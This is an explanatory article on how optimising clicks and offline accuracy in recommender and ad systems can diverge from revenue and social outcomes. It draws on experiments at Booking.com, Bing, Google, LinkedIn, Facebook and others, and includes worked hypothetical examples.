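# Higher-order effects of deployed models: how optimising clicks can diverge from revenue and from social outcomes

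## What are higher-order effects, and where do clicks fit in?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person when there are too many to browse. The items might be news stories, videos, songs, products or posts from friends. Advertising systems do much the same with paid items. Most of these systems use machine-learning models to predict how a person will react to an item, and the companies that run them judge the models day to day by metrics that change quickly. The classic metric is the click-through rate (CTR), the number of clicks on an item divided by the number of times the system showed it. An item shown 1,000 times and clicked 40 times has a CTR of 4 per cent.

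A news site's publisher wants readers who come back and bring in money through subscriptions or advertising. The readers want to learn something or pass the time. People who have never opened the site also have a stake in it, because they share a town and an electorate with its readers. Click-through rate (CTR) is a proxy for these interests, meaning a measurable quantity that people optimise in place of the goal they want.

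The first-order effect of a deployed model, meaning one that serves real users, is its direct change to an online metric, such as click-through rate (CTR). The second-order effect is the resulting change in outcomes the organisation wants, such as long-run revenue or retention (how many users stay). The third-order effect is the resulting change for people and society, such as in users' welfare or political attitudes. Higher-order effects are the second- and third-order effects together.

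### From stored data to public life

Engineers can score a model before any user sees its output. They hide part of a store of past behaviour, train the model on the rest, and measure how well it predicts the hidden part, which gives the offline score. Das, Datar and colleagues (2007), in *Google News Personalization*, did this for the list of recommended stories that Google News showed to signed-in readers, training on 80 per cent of each reader's clicks and testing on the other 20 per cent. Precision was the share of recommended stories that the reader had clicked; recall was the share of the hidden clicks that the recommendations had covered. Both figures concern past behaviour, and Jannach, Lerche and Zanker (2018), in *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, remark that such tests reward algorithms that "post-dict" rather than predict. Yet when Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping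 the McNamara Fallacy*, looked at 117 papers on recommender systems from two large AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, they found that over 92 per cent relied on offline experiments alone.

The model is then tested on people, usually with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to two versions of a product and compares the results. Das and colleagues used a similar method. They interleaved stories picked by competing algorithms in a single list, rotated which algorithm went first so that none gained an advantage from the top position, and counted the clicks on each one's stories. Over five to six months and millions of readers, two versions of their combined algorithm drew on average 38 per cent more clicks than a plain list of the most popular stories. They explicitly assumed that readers click on stories they like, so the ratio of clicks measures relative quality. Occasionally the popularity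 list won because it included a very popular piece of Hollywood gossip. Their assumption implies that it was the better recommender on those days, though a newspaper editor might disagree.

Few large platforms still rank by clicks alone. A video service, to take the illustration in *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023), may predict whether a user will click on a video, how long the user will watch, and whether a thumbs-up will follow. It then adds the predictions up, typically in a linear formula:

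score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × expected minutes watched + w₃ × P(thumbs-up)

P stands for probability, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each behaviour counts. Engagement is observed behaviour, such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent, combined into a score for ranking. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) defines engagement as ordinary user behaviour that is "thought to correlate with value" to the user, the platform or somebody else. By that definition, engagement is a proxy for value, and the weights reflect somebody's opinion about what each behaviour is worth.

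Business results follow engagement, but how they follow depends on the business. *A Survey of Real-World Recommender Systems* (Zou and Sun, 2025) describes how a click in an online shop may lead to a purchase, whose size also matters. A system that recommends appealing but very cheap goods can do well on clicks and on the conversion rate (how often a recommendation ends in a purchase) and still disappoint on the total value of goods sold. For news and music services, the link to revenue is mostly less direct, with more time on the platform giving them more chances to sell memberships or show advertisements. Effects on people and society are the furthest removed from the click, because they come from how months of reading and watching affect what people know and how they feel.

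Dividing effects into three orders is a convenience, and other writers on these systems divide them differently. Jannach and Bauer sort effects by who gains or loses: consumers, organisations, and communities or society at large. They also use a four-layer scheme, which for a music service runs down from lasting profitability to engagement, a suitable mix of familiar and new songs, and finally the measurements. In Zou and Sun's shop, the chain of effects has three or four links before it extends beyond the company's own accounts. An effect's order is the number of steps of inference between it and the number on the dashboard, not how long it takes to occur. A false headline, for example, can mislead a reader in the same second that the click registers.

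Later steps in the chain also affect earlier ones. When a Google News reader clicked on a story, the system stored the click and raised that story's count among readers with similar histories, so one person's reaction changed what other people saw next and became data for later models. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) classifies feedback loops of this general kind and the ways they amplify biases over time.

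### Why designers moved from ratings to clicks

The early systems relied on ratings from users. GroupLens, launched in the mid-1990s for readers of the Usenet discussion forums, collected ratings that took a single keystroke, and Netflix at first used star ratings. According to *Beyond Engagement*, a workshop report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil-society groups, designers turned to behaviour because they could not get users to rate every post they read or film they watched. By the mid-2000s, Google News was using click histories for personalisation.

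Behavioural data such as clicks is attractive because it accumulates without anyone having to ask for it. Stray and colleagues say there is many orders of magnitude more of it than of survey data or paid annotation. Rating an item, by contrast, takes effort and brings the user no immediate return, and Jannach and colleagues point out that most items in Amazon's catalogue have no ratings. Few users rate items, and *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes a bias among them towards more expressive people. Similarly, workshop participants who ran recommenders told Partnership on AI that only one or two per cent of their users ever adjusted a control.

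Clicks are also immediate, which matters a great deal for a news service. The stories that interest people at any moment are mostly a couple of hours old, so a rating that arrives a week later is too late to be useful. Das and colleagues thought that a model more than a few hours old might be out of date.

Designers can also attribute a click to one displayed item. The log records which story the system showed, where it appeared and whether the reader clicked on it, which gives a model a labelled example to learn from. No such record exists for well-being. If a reader feels better informed in March than in January, no log entry connects the change to a particular story. Partnership on AI similarly notes that a platform can easily tell whether showing an article led to a click or a share, but that it is much harder to tell whether the article benefited the reader or public discussion.

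The move was convenient, but it also had a reasonable argument behind it. Jannach and colleagues note that many people use stars to grade a film's quality rather than to report how much they enjoyed it, and enjoyment is probably the better guide to what to recommend next. People's behaviour might therefore be more reliable than their ratings. That seems right up to a point, since some people give five stars to a long documentary but watch sitcoms every evening, and recommendations based on ratings alone would serve them badly.

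Still, Das and colleagues acknowledged that treating a click as a positive vote is noisier than using star ratings, and that clicks carry no information about dislike. The absence of a click was ambiguous too, because they worried that the summaries on Google News were so good that an interested reader might never need to click. A click may also be an accident, as *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) notes, and a purchase may be a present for someone else. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) adds that people may reply to a post out of anger. According to *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, some users now click, or avoid clicking, on purpose to steer their feeds, so their behaviour is no longer always spontaneous evidence of interest.

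Partnership on AI describes clickbait as existing "entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". The size of that difference can be calculated once the right quantities are known.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a news app shows its users a million items and earns $0.10 each time a user reads an article to the end. The company behind it compares two rankers, A and B, and B favours headlines that withhold the point of the story.

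| | Ranker A | Ranker B |
|---|---|---|
| Items shown | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| CTR | 4% | 5% |
| Clicks | 40,000 | 50,000 |
| Share of clicked articles that users read | 60% | 40% |
| Reads | 24,000 | 20,000 |
| Revenue at $0.10 a read | $2,400 | $2,000 |

CTR rises by a quarter and revenue falls by a sixth. Nothing mysterious is going on, since revenue is a product of several factors:

revenue = items shown × CTR × share read × price per read

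Ranker B raised the CTR but lowered the share of opened articles that users read by proportionally more. At a CTR of 5 per cent, users would have had to read 48 per cent of the articles they opened for B to match ranker A, but they read only 40 per cent. A team that measured only the CTR would have launched B and reported a success.

Whether ranker B earns more or less than ranker A depends on how the app makes its money. Suppose it earned $0.05 for every click, from an advertisement that loads with the page, and nothing for reads. Ranker B would then bring in $2,500 and ranker A $2,000, so the ranker with more clicks would also earn more, at least for that day. Jannach and Bauer call CTR a misleading target because they judge that a higher CTR usually fails to bring an organisation more value in the long run, but they make an exception for certain business models, such as those based on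 advertising impressions. The $2,400 is also only a short-run figure. The table doesn't show whether the users who opened 30,000 articles under ranker B and abandoned them will still have the app next year.

The table is even less useful for judging the effect on readers. An abandoned article may have taken four seconds of a reader's time, and its headline may have left a false impression that the fifth paragraph would have corrected. One would need to know which articles readers opened, whether they were glad they had read the ones they finished, and what they would have done otherwise, because someone who would have read the same story in another app is no worse off.

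For public debate, the content of the articles matters more than the number of reads. If A's 24,000 reads were mostly rumour and B's 20,000 mostly court reporting, B might have served the public better even though it lost money. A week's A/B test of clicks and revenue would not show this difference, nor would it show whether all readers cut back slightly or one group stopped reading about politics altogether, or whether publishers who saw B's traffic began to write their headlines to suit it.

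The example combines three claims that need separate evidence. The simplest is that a gain in an offline score or in CTR can leave the later quantities unchanged or make them worse. The invented numbers show only that this is possible. Experiments on real products are needed to measure how often it happens and how bad it is.

A separate claim is that the further an effect lies from the click, the harder it is to tie to one model. This could be true even if every link were sound. Stray and colleagues note that it is difficult to separate the effects of a recommender from what users create, read and share across several platforms. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) objects that research on the societal impact of machine learning typically examines individual models, although one person may face decisions made by many of them.

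The remaining claim is that the pattern resembles Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people use it as a target. The law would describe what happened only if clicks were a good guide to reads before the app began optimising for them, and became a worse guide because of it. Rankers A and B differ in CTR and revenue, but the table has no data on how well clicks tracked reads before the optimisation began.

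## Does a more accurate model earn more money?

Booking.com, an online travel agency, has tested this on its own products. By 2019 it was using about 150 machine-learning models, including ones that predicted whether a user was planning a family trip, chose what to show from guests' reviews, and recommended destinations. *150 successful machine learning models* (Bernardi, Mavridis and Estevez, 2019) compared new models' offline gains with their effect on the business and found almost no relationship.

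### Twenty-three upgrades at Booking.com

Every comparison started from a model that had already proved its value in a randomised controlled trial (an A/B test). The company's data scientists built a new model for the same job and scored both offline, on stored data. The models were either classifiers, which sort cases into categories, or rankers, which put items in order. For classifiers, the score was the ROC AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case (a real family trip, say) a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. For rankers, it was the mean reciprocal rank, an average over many lists in which a list scores 1 if the right item comes first and a quarter if it comes fourth.

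The company then compared the two models in a new trial on real users and recorded the relative difference in a business metric, such as the conversion rate or the number of customer service tickets or cancellations. Over 23 comparisons, involving 46 models, the correlation between the percentage gain offline and the percentage gain in the business metric was about −0.1, according to Data Science Central's *Surprise*, an article on the paper. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relationship between the two gains, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

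With only 23 points, the correlation of −0.1 is an imprecise estimate. The usual approximation gives a 90 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.44 to 0.26, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate negative link to a modest positive one, but they count against a strong positive link. Even at a correlation of 0.26, offline gains would account for only about 7 per cent of the variation in business gains.

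The true link may still be stronger than the correlation of −0.1 suggests. Trials measure business gains with error, which pulls the correlation towards zero. The calculation also combines different metrics, and a 2 per cent rise in a classifier's AUC may not represent the same progress as a 2 per cent rise in a ranker's reciprocal rank. Most importantly, all the baselines were already successful, so the figure reflects only further improvements to a product that already worked. Comparisons with crude models, or with no model at all, would have covered a much wider range of accuracy, and money would probably have risen with accuracy over much of that range. The result also comes from one company, whose customers may travel only once or twice a year and leave little history to learn from, and Bernardi and colleagues warn against generalising too far.

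Booking.com's successful machine-learning projects tended to bring higher returns than its other successful projects, although a comparison among successes can't show how often either kind fails. Bernardi and colleagues also report that some of their most powerful improvements came from changing the problem that a model solved. For instance, they might infer a user's preferences from the text of guest reviews instead of from clicks. Offline scores are poorly suited to measuring such gains, because models that solve different problems can't be compared on the same test.

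### Where the extra accuracy goes

Bernardi and colleagues suggest four explanations for the lack of a link between accuracy and earnings. The simplest is what they call value saturation, which means that a product can run out of value to extract. If nearly everyone who is going to book already sees a suitable hotel near the top of the page, a better ranker can improve the rest of the list without increasing bookings.

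A better model may also change the page for only a few people. Motohashi (2019), in *論文解説 150 Successful Machine Learning Models*, a Japanese commentary on the paper, gives an example in which the old model predicts correctly for 80 of every 100 users. The new model corrects 10 of the old model's 20 mistakes and makes 5 new ones, so it predicts correctly for 85. The two models disagree about only 15 users. Booking.com runs its trials on the users for whom the models disagree, since the others can only add noise. As both models improve, that group tends to shrink, leaving fewer people in whom to detect a gain.

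Over-optimising a proxy is more worrying, because a model that predicts the proxy better can do harm. A supervised model needs an outcome to learn from, and clicks are far more plentiful than bookings. One Booking.com model learned to recommend hotels very similar to the one the user was looking at. Users clicked, presumably to compare them all, so a model like this does well on its own offline score, but the abundance of near-identical choices ended up hurting conversion. In the paper's words, as quoted by Data Science Central, over-optimising proxies leads to "distracting the user away from their goal".

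The remaining explanation is that travellers can find it unsettling when a recommender predicts their next destination too well. Bernardi and colleagues call this effect the "uncanny valley", borrowing the term for the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. It is hard to know how much weight to give this explanation, since users who close the page rarely say why.

Whether a company should keep improving its models depends on which of these explanations applies. Under value saturation, improving accuracy further is wasted effort. If the models' predictions differ for only a few users, the gain may be real but too small for the trial to detect, and a longer trial might detect it. If the proxy is over-optimised, further accuracy makes matters worse until somebody changes the target. A correlation near zero is compatible with any mixture of these, so a manager can't use it to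 work out which one applies to a particular product.

More accurate models often need more computation, so a model can make better predictions and still lose bookings by slowing the page. When Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages, an increase of about 30 per cent in latency (the delay before a page responds) reduced conversion by about 0.5 per cent. The company's trial designs can separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the predictions. One group of users gets a page with no model running, another gets a page where the model runs but its output stays hidden, and a third sees the output. The difference between the first two groups measures the effect of the delay.

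### An auction where the worse forecast picks the better ad

Greater accuracy should raise revenue most directly in advertising. In most online ad auctions, an advertiser pays only when somebody clicks, so the auctioneer must estimate the value of each showing by multiplying the ad's bid by its predicted CTR. An ad with a bid of $4 and a true CTR of 1.0 per cent is worth 4.0 cents per showing. An ad with a bid of $2 and a true CTR of 2.2 per cent is worth 4.4 cents, so it should win.

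The auctioneer doesn't know the true rates, so it has to rely on a model. Here are two hypothetical models, C and D, alongside a perfect forecast.

| | Perfect forecast | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted CTR of the $4 ad | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Predicted CTR of the $2 ad | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.5% |
| Bid × predicted CTR, $4 ad | 4.0 cents | 4.8 cents | 2.0 cents |
| Bid × predicted CTR, $2 ad | 4.4 cents | 4.6 cents | 3.0 cents |
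| Winner | $2 ad | $4 ad | $2 ad |
| True worth of the winner per showing | 4.4 cents | 4.0 cents | 4.4 cents |
| Auctioneer's income under a second-price rule | 4.0 cents | 3.8 cents | 2.9 cents |

Model C misses the true rates by 0.2 and 0.1 percentage points, and model D misses them by 0.5 and 0.7. D's mean squared error is about fifteen times as large as C's, yet D picks the right ad and C picks the wrong one. The $2 ad is the right choice whenever its CTR is more than twice that of the $4 ad. C estimates the ratio at 1.9, just below 2, so it picks the $4 ad. D's estimate of 3 is too high, but it still leads to the right choice because it is above 2.

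Hummel and McAfee (2017), in *Loss Functions for Predicted Click-Through Rates in Auctions for Online Advertising*, work out what an auctioneer should measure instead. A loss function is the formula that assigns a penalty to each error while a model trains. Let b be an ad's bid, p its true CTR, q its predicted CTR and A the best rival's value per showing, which varies from auction to auction with density g(A). A wrong prediction does damage only when A falls between the ad's true value, bp, and its predicted value, bq, because only then does the wrong ad win. The damage is the difference in value between the two ads. Written as a cost, the expected loss is therefore

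loss = ∫ (A − bp) g(A) dA, taken from A = bp to A = bq.

If rival values were spread evenly over the whole range, this would reduce to squared error. But they bunch together, and studies of search advertising find that a log-normal distribution (a hump with a long right-hand tail) fits them better. Suppose an advertiser bids $1 per click and most rivals are worth less than 2 cents a showing. Whether the model predicts a CTR of 2 or 3 per cent then makes little difference, because the ad will win nearly every time. The standard loss functions, squared error and log likelihood, still penalise the larger error much more heavily. Training with them therefore puts a lot of weight on errors that cost nothing and too little on small errors in close contests.

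The argument so far has concerned the value of the ad on display, which economists call efficiency, and not the auctioneer's income. Under a second-price rule, the winner pays the lowest bid per click that would still have won. With model D, the $2 ad has to beat a score of 2.0 cents, which takes a bid of $1.33 at a predicted CTR of 1.5 per cent. Users click at the true rate of 2.2 per cent, so the auctioneer collects 2.9 cents per showing. With model C, the advertiser with the $4 ad pays $3.83 per click at a true rate of 1.0 per cent, so the auctioneer collects 3.8 cents. Model D selects the better ad, but the auctioneer earns less because the advertiser keeps more of the ad's value.

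Hummel and McAfee advise against training the model on revenue, because it would learn to produce biased CTR estimates. It would understate the CTRs of ads with large bids, so that those advertisers had to pay more for each click, and overstate the CTRs of ads with small bids, so that they pushed up the price for the ads that beat them. This leaves aside how advertisers would react in the long run.

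This seems to have little effect on actual auctions. Hummel and McAfee simulated auctions with a thousand contexts and deliberately flawed prediction models, training each model once with log likelihood and once with a practical approximation to their own loss function. The approximation always produced higher efficiency than log likelihood, but never by more than 0.14 per cent. In one set of twelve simulations, revenue fell in seven even though efficiency rose in all twelve. They then ran a live experiment on AdSense, Google's service for placing ads on other companies' websites. Revenue changed by −0.01 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval −0.18 to 0.17) and efficiency by 0.03 per cent (−0.56 to 0.61). Detecting gains as small as those in comparable simulations would have required more than 400 times as much traffic.

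That experiment compared two ways of training a model, so it does not show that accuracy is worthless. The same paper includes a rough calculation of what accuracy could be worth. If a new model improved every predicted CTR by 10 per cent, the winner would change in about one auction in ten, and in those auctions the new winner would be worth about 5 per cent more than the old one. The overall efficiency gain would be about half of one per cent. That would be valuable to a large advertising company, but it would have fallen inside the margin of error of the AdSense trial, so the trial could not have distinguished it from no gain.

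The choice of metric still matters when engineers compare models offline. Hummel and McAfee cite Chapelle (2015), who computed their loss on traffic logs from the advertising company Criteo and found that it tracked economic outcomes better than squared error did.

### When offline scores do predict sales

Amazon's results are much more favourable to offline testing. *How Well do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance of Product Ranking Models?* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) compared 114 pairs of rankers for its product search by interleaving each pair's results, much as Google News had done with its stories. The better ranker was the one that led to more units purchased. The researchers then replayed about two million real queries offline and computed 36 metrics to see which ones would have led to the same choice.

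The best metrics were versions of NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), which gives a ranker credit for every purchased product in its list, with less credit for lower positions, and divides the total by the total for the ideal ordering. The ranker with the higher NDCG also won online in 94 per cent of the 114 pairs, and in 97 per cent of the 101 pairs where the online difference was statistically significant.

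The results differ from Booking.com's partly because the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues asked only which ranker was better, whereas the correlation at Booking.com concerned how much better. An offline score could identify the better ranker almost every time and still be useless for predicting the size of the improvement. Interleaving is also a less demanding test than a full trial. It shows which ranker's products shoppers choose from a mixed list, but not whether they would have bought more in total with one ranker than with the other.

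The more instructive difference is in the labels, the outcomes against which the offline metric scores a ranker. At Amazon the best metrics used purchases as labels, and the business metric was also purchases, so the two measured nearly the same thing. Wang and colleagues also tried labelling each product with its probability of purchase, roughly the number of purchases divided by the number of times shoppers saw it. Agreement with the online result dropped to between 62 and 75 per cent of the 114 pairs. One possible reason is that even if half of the few people who see a niche product buy it, they add little to the number of units sold. These labels were, if anything, slightly better at finding statistically significant differences between rankers, so an engineer who chose a metric on that basis would have chosen one that, in most versions, was wrong about the winner more than a quarter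 of the time.

How well offline metrics predict revenue also depends on the model's place in the ad system. Advertising platforms usually choose ads in stages. Matching selects candidates from the full stock of ads, and pre-ranking narrows them down before the final ranking. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) plots offline metrics against online revenue for models that each served at least 5 per cent of traffic. The correlation was generally higher at pre-ranking than at matching. Matching often uses several parallel pathways, so a model that controls only one of them can improve a great deal while most candidates still come from the others. The paper therefore advises keeping a dominant pathway if engineers want offline metrics to remain a good guide. However, each point on its plots represents one model on one day, so many of the points may not be independent.

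At Airbnb, which lets people rent out their homes to travellers, some new ranking models raised bookings and others did not. *Applying deep learning to Airbnb search* (Haldar and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company replaced an older ranking model with neural networks. The first network to go live left bookings unchanged, and its main benefit was showing that the new system could handle live traffic. The first big gain in bookings came when the engineers trained the network directly on NDCG, using pairs of listings in which the guest had booked one and passed over the other. In later versions, the offline score and bookings rose together. Haldar and colleagues admit that this history is selective, because failed attempts outnumbered successful ones. Still, the link between the offline score and bookings was real enough for the company to build on. The offline labels were again bookings.

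At Airbnb, clicks were a less reliable guide to bookings. *OptiCover* (2026) describes a system that chooses each listing's cover photo, replacing the host's choice. The system's model learned to predict CTR from five weeks of home-page engagement data. Airbnb then tried the same model on the search page, where it chose the eligible photo with the highest predicted CTR. The paper concludes from this test that more engagement on a page does not necessarily bring more bookings. The change of page may partly explain the result, since the model had learned from people browsing the home page and was now choosing photos for people with a particular trip in mind. Airbnb also tested a version that first narrows the choice to photos that fit the guest's search, then picks the one with the highest predicted CTR.

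## When do more clicks or more ads reduce revenue later?

A bug in an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, gave some users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that distinct queries per user rose by over 10 per cent and revenue per user by over 30 per cent. Bing's executives had query share (Bing's share of all searches) and revenue per search among their main long-term goals, so the bug looked like an improvement on both.

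When Bing showed worse search results, people who couldn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked on more ads, because the ads looked more relevant beside the worse results. Clicks at Booking.com and Airbnb were a poor guide to bookings, but at Bing revenue itself was misleading, because revenue during an experiment is only a proxy for revenue over several years.

### Why Bing preferred to count sessions

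Kohavi and colleagues break the number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. In an A/B test the designers fix the number of users in each group, so only sessions per user and queries per session can change. A better search engine should raise sessions per user, because satisfied users come back, and lower queries per session, because people find their answers with fewer searches. Queries per session can also fall because people give up. A target that multiplies the two metrics together therefore rewards an engine when people have to search again to find an answer.

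Suppose 1,000 users each start 10 sessions a month and type 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug that makes them type 2.2 queries per session raises the total to 22,000. If frustration later cuts their sessions to 8 a month, the total drops to 17,600, even though they still type 2.2 queries per session. Sessions per user would have correctly indicated the harm as soon as people started to stay away, and Bing made it a key component of its criterion for judging experiments.

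Kohavi and colleagues argue that the bug would eventually have lost Bing money, much as a shop that raises its prices gains revenue until customers go elsewhere. They did not measure that loss. Sessions would have had to fall by about 23 per cent, a large drop, to cancel a 30 per cent gain in revenue per user with everything else unchanged. There is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2013 study in which Bing deliberately degraded its results. Users put more effort into refining their queries, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

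Extra ads can produce the same pattern without any bug. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (Rashid and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) reports a 66-day experiment on over five million users of an Android app store in Asia. The store had previously placed one ad above its ordinary search results, and the experiment showed some users as many as six. Six ads raised revenue per user by 43 per cent. Searches per user rose by up to 3 per cent, but users installed up to 5 per cent fewer apps through search, and daily engagement fell by up to 2.2 per cent. Engagement also trended downwards during the experiment among users who saw at least four ads per search.

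Still, six ads earned far more than one throughout those 66 days. The other factors behind revenue would have had to fall by a further 30 per cent to cancel the gain.

### How users learn to ignore ads

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, use an identity that shows where such a fall could come from. In simplified form:

ad revenue = sessions × ads per session × clicks per ad × price per click

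Adding ads immediately raises the number of ads per session, but the other three factors can fall later as users stop noticing ads, visit less often, or click without buying, which leads advertisers to lower their bids. With 10 per cent more ads per session, revenue falls only if the product of the other three factors drops by more than about 9 per cent.

Google's search-ads team, which studied clicks per ad, calls a decline in users' willingness to click "ads blindness" and an increase "ads sightedness". In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) point out that an experiment's short-term effect does not always predict what happens once users have adjusted. Running the experiment for longer isn't enough. After three months, the difference between the groups combines what users have learned with the immediate effect of seeing a different page, and that immediate effect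 drifts with the seasons and with other changes to the system. Their summary of the work, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, reports that they found it basically impossible to remove this drift by statistical modelling.

Their solution was to add a post-period. For some months, one group sees the extra ads while the other sees the normal page. Then both groups see the same page, so any remaining difference in how they click must come from their earlier experience. Comparing the groups on identical pages before the experiment checks that they were alike to begin with.

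A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, so Google added a second comparison that works while the treatment is running. Its experiments identify users by cookies, small files that let a website recognise a browser. In the ordinary "cookie" experiment, the same browsers see the extra ads every day. In the "cookie-day" experiment, Google draws a new random set of browsers each day from a large pool that nearly always sees the normal page. On any given day, both sets see the extra ads, but only people in the cookie experiment have had time to get used to them.

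Suppose browsers with three months' experience click on 2.7 per cent of ads and newly drawn browsers click on 3.0 per cent. Both groups see the same pages, so the 10 per cent shortfall measures learning. If the treatment had raised the number of ads per session by 10 per cent and nothing else had changed, revenue would now be 1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99 times its old level. A test of a few days would have shown a gain of nearly 10 per cent.

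Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to ad load and ranking in this way. Willingness to click approached a new level along a curve that they could approximate by an exponential:

learned effect after t days = L × (1 − e^(−kt))

L is the eventual effect and k is the speed of learning. One value of k fit all ten changes reasonably well. The curve describes whole groups of users, not individuals. Sigerson and colleagues' paper came out of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Participants estimated that the effects of some ranking changes on daily active users of social media had a half-life of about a month. If users learned about ads at that speed, then on this curve a two-week test would capture 28 per cent of the eventual change in behaviour and a three-month test about 88 per cent.

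Some of the ten groups learned to avoid ads and others became more willing to click on them, depending on the quality of the ads they had seen. Hohnhold and colleagues measured quality by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to. They used these studies to build a model that predicts the long-term change from quality measures available in the short term. They had very few data points, because each one was a study with about three months of treatment. Changes to the page's visual design were also much harder to model than changes to ad load or ranking.

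As a result, Google changed its auction's ad-ranking function in 2011 and cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50 per cent over two years. The revised function accounts for an ad's long-term effect on users, with more weight on their satisfaction after a click. In the earlier auction example, an ad worth 4.4 cents a showing beat one worth 4.0 cents. If the winner led to a disappointing page and discouraged later clicks worth 0.5 cents, its net value was 3.9 cents and it should have lost.

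Hohnhold and colleagues report that the mobile cut had a positive business impact, but their summary gives no revenue figure. In the abstract of the 2015 paper, they suggest more cautiously that fewer ads across the internet at large could be neutral or even positive for business in the long term. Their experiments randomise users, so they can't show how advertisers respond, for instance by bidding more for the remaining slots.

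### Why fewer ads may not bring users back

LinkedIn's results were less dramatic. Yan and colleagues varied the minimum gap between ads in the mobile feed from three to nine items, against a standard gap of six. They adapted Google's cookie-day design, assigning about a million members to each fixed gap and comparing them with a pool of about 50 million who saw the altered gap only 0.42 per cent of the time. After three months, the denser feed still earned more. Learning had lowered clicks per ad and revenue, but by much less than the immediate gain. The loss from learning was still growing when they reported it, especially among members who visited rarely, so the three-month figure understates the eventual loss.

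Showing fewer ads can even lead people to use a search engine less. Sahni and Zhang (2024) analysed an experiment on 3.3 million US users of a search engine, some of whom saw fewer prominent ads. The reduction was small. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan describe it as a change from an average of 1 ad above the ordinary results to 0.83. Revenue fell, as one would expect, but the users who saw fewer ads also used the search engine less, and the drop was larger among people who used rival engines too. Sahni and Zhang attribute the drop in use to the loss of information that ads can carry and the engine's ranking lacks. A new plumbing firm with few links to its website may rank badly in the ordinary results but still be what someone with a burst pipe needs. With fewer ads, the newest tenth of websites lost 10 per cent of their traffic.

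This fits Google's finding about quality, because an ad's effect on later visits depends on whether it is more useful than the result it pushes down the page. In the app-store experiment, extra ad slots brought substantial revenue on searches where ads often led to installs and none where they seldom did, but installs fell on both kinds of search. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan built an algorithm that used recent results to choose the number of ads for each search term. In a 22-day deployment, it earned essentially the same revenue as always showing five ads, with about 3 per cent more installs.

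Showing more ads seems to have only a modest effect on how much people use Facebook. Since 2013, the company has randomly assigned some people, when they open an account, to a group that sees almost no ads. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) compared this group, then 0.5 per cent of all users, with users who saw ads. In a week of March 2022, surveyed users who saw ads spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook than those in the almost ad-free group. The two groups put a similar cash value on access to Facebook, though this is better evidence about users' welfare than about revenue.

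Even the 9.4 per cent needn't be a loss to Facebook, because users may have spent some of that time on advertisers' websites after clicking. But the survey covered only people who had used Facebook within the last month, so it would miss anyone whom ads had driven away altogether and could understate the harm from ads. The paper reports no revenue figures, and four of its seven authors worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, when it appeared.

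An experiment run from outside the company produced a similar result. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,810 American Facebook users who agreed to install a browser extension. For some users, the extension hid 82 per cent of the ads they would have seen. Their active time rose by only 6 per cent over six weeks, and the effect on a broader index of engagement remained small after nineteen weeks. For others, the extension kept the number of ads the same but showed them ads that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. In the long run, these users spent 13 per cent less active time on the site. The larger effect of swapping ads again suggests that their quality matters more than their number. However, the extension worked only on desktop computers, and many participants had dropped out by the end.

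These responses imply that 10 per cent more ads would reduce time on Facebook by less than 1 per cent. That drop would be far too small to cancel the gain in ad revenue, at least near the current ad load. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against applying their result to much higher loads, which nobody in their experiment saw.

Listeners on Pandora, a music-streaming service, were more sensitive to ads. Audio ads interrupt the music, and listeners can't scroll past them. Pandora varied the number of ads for 21 months, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues summarise the results. Listening fell steadily as ads increased, and the effect over the whole period was three times what a month-long experiment would have suggested. But more ads also led some listeners to pay for an ad-free subscription, so a user who listens to the free service less because of ads may end up paying more. Pandora would have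 to count both advertising and subscription income to know whether the extra ads raised revenue.

The experiments give good evidence that a short test can overstate the profit from extra ads, but much less evidence that total revenue ends up lower than it would have been with fewer ads. The strongest case of lower revenue is Google's mobile search, and the account of it comes from the company itself.

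### When the short run is a good guide

Most changes to an online service probably have effects in the same direction in the long run as in a short test. Sigerson and colleagues found broad agreement at the workshop that reversals are rare, and that published reports exaggerate the problem because reversals make better stories. In an analysis of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months in 95 per cent of cases. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they could not find one experiment where a statistically significant result had become significant in the opposite direction.

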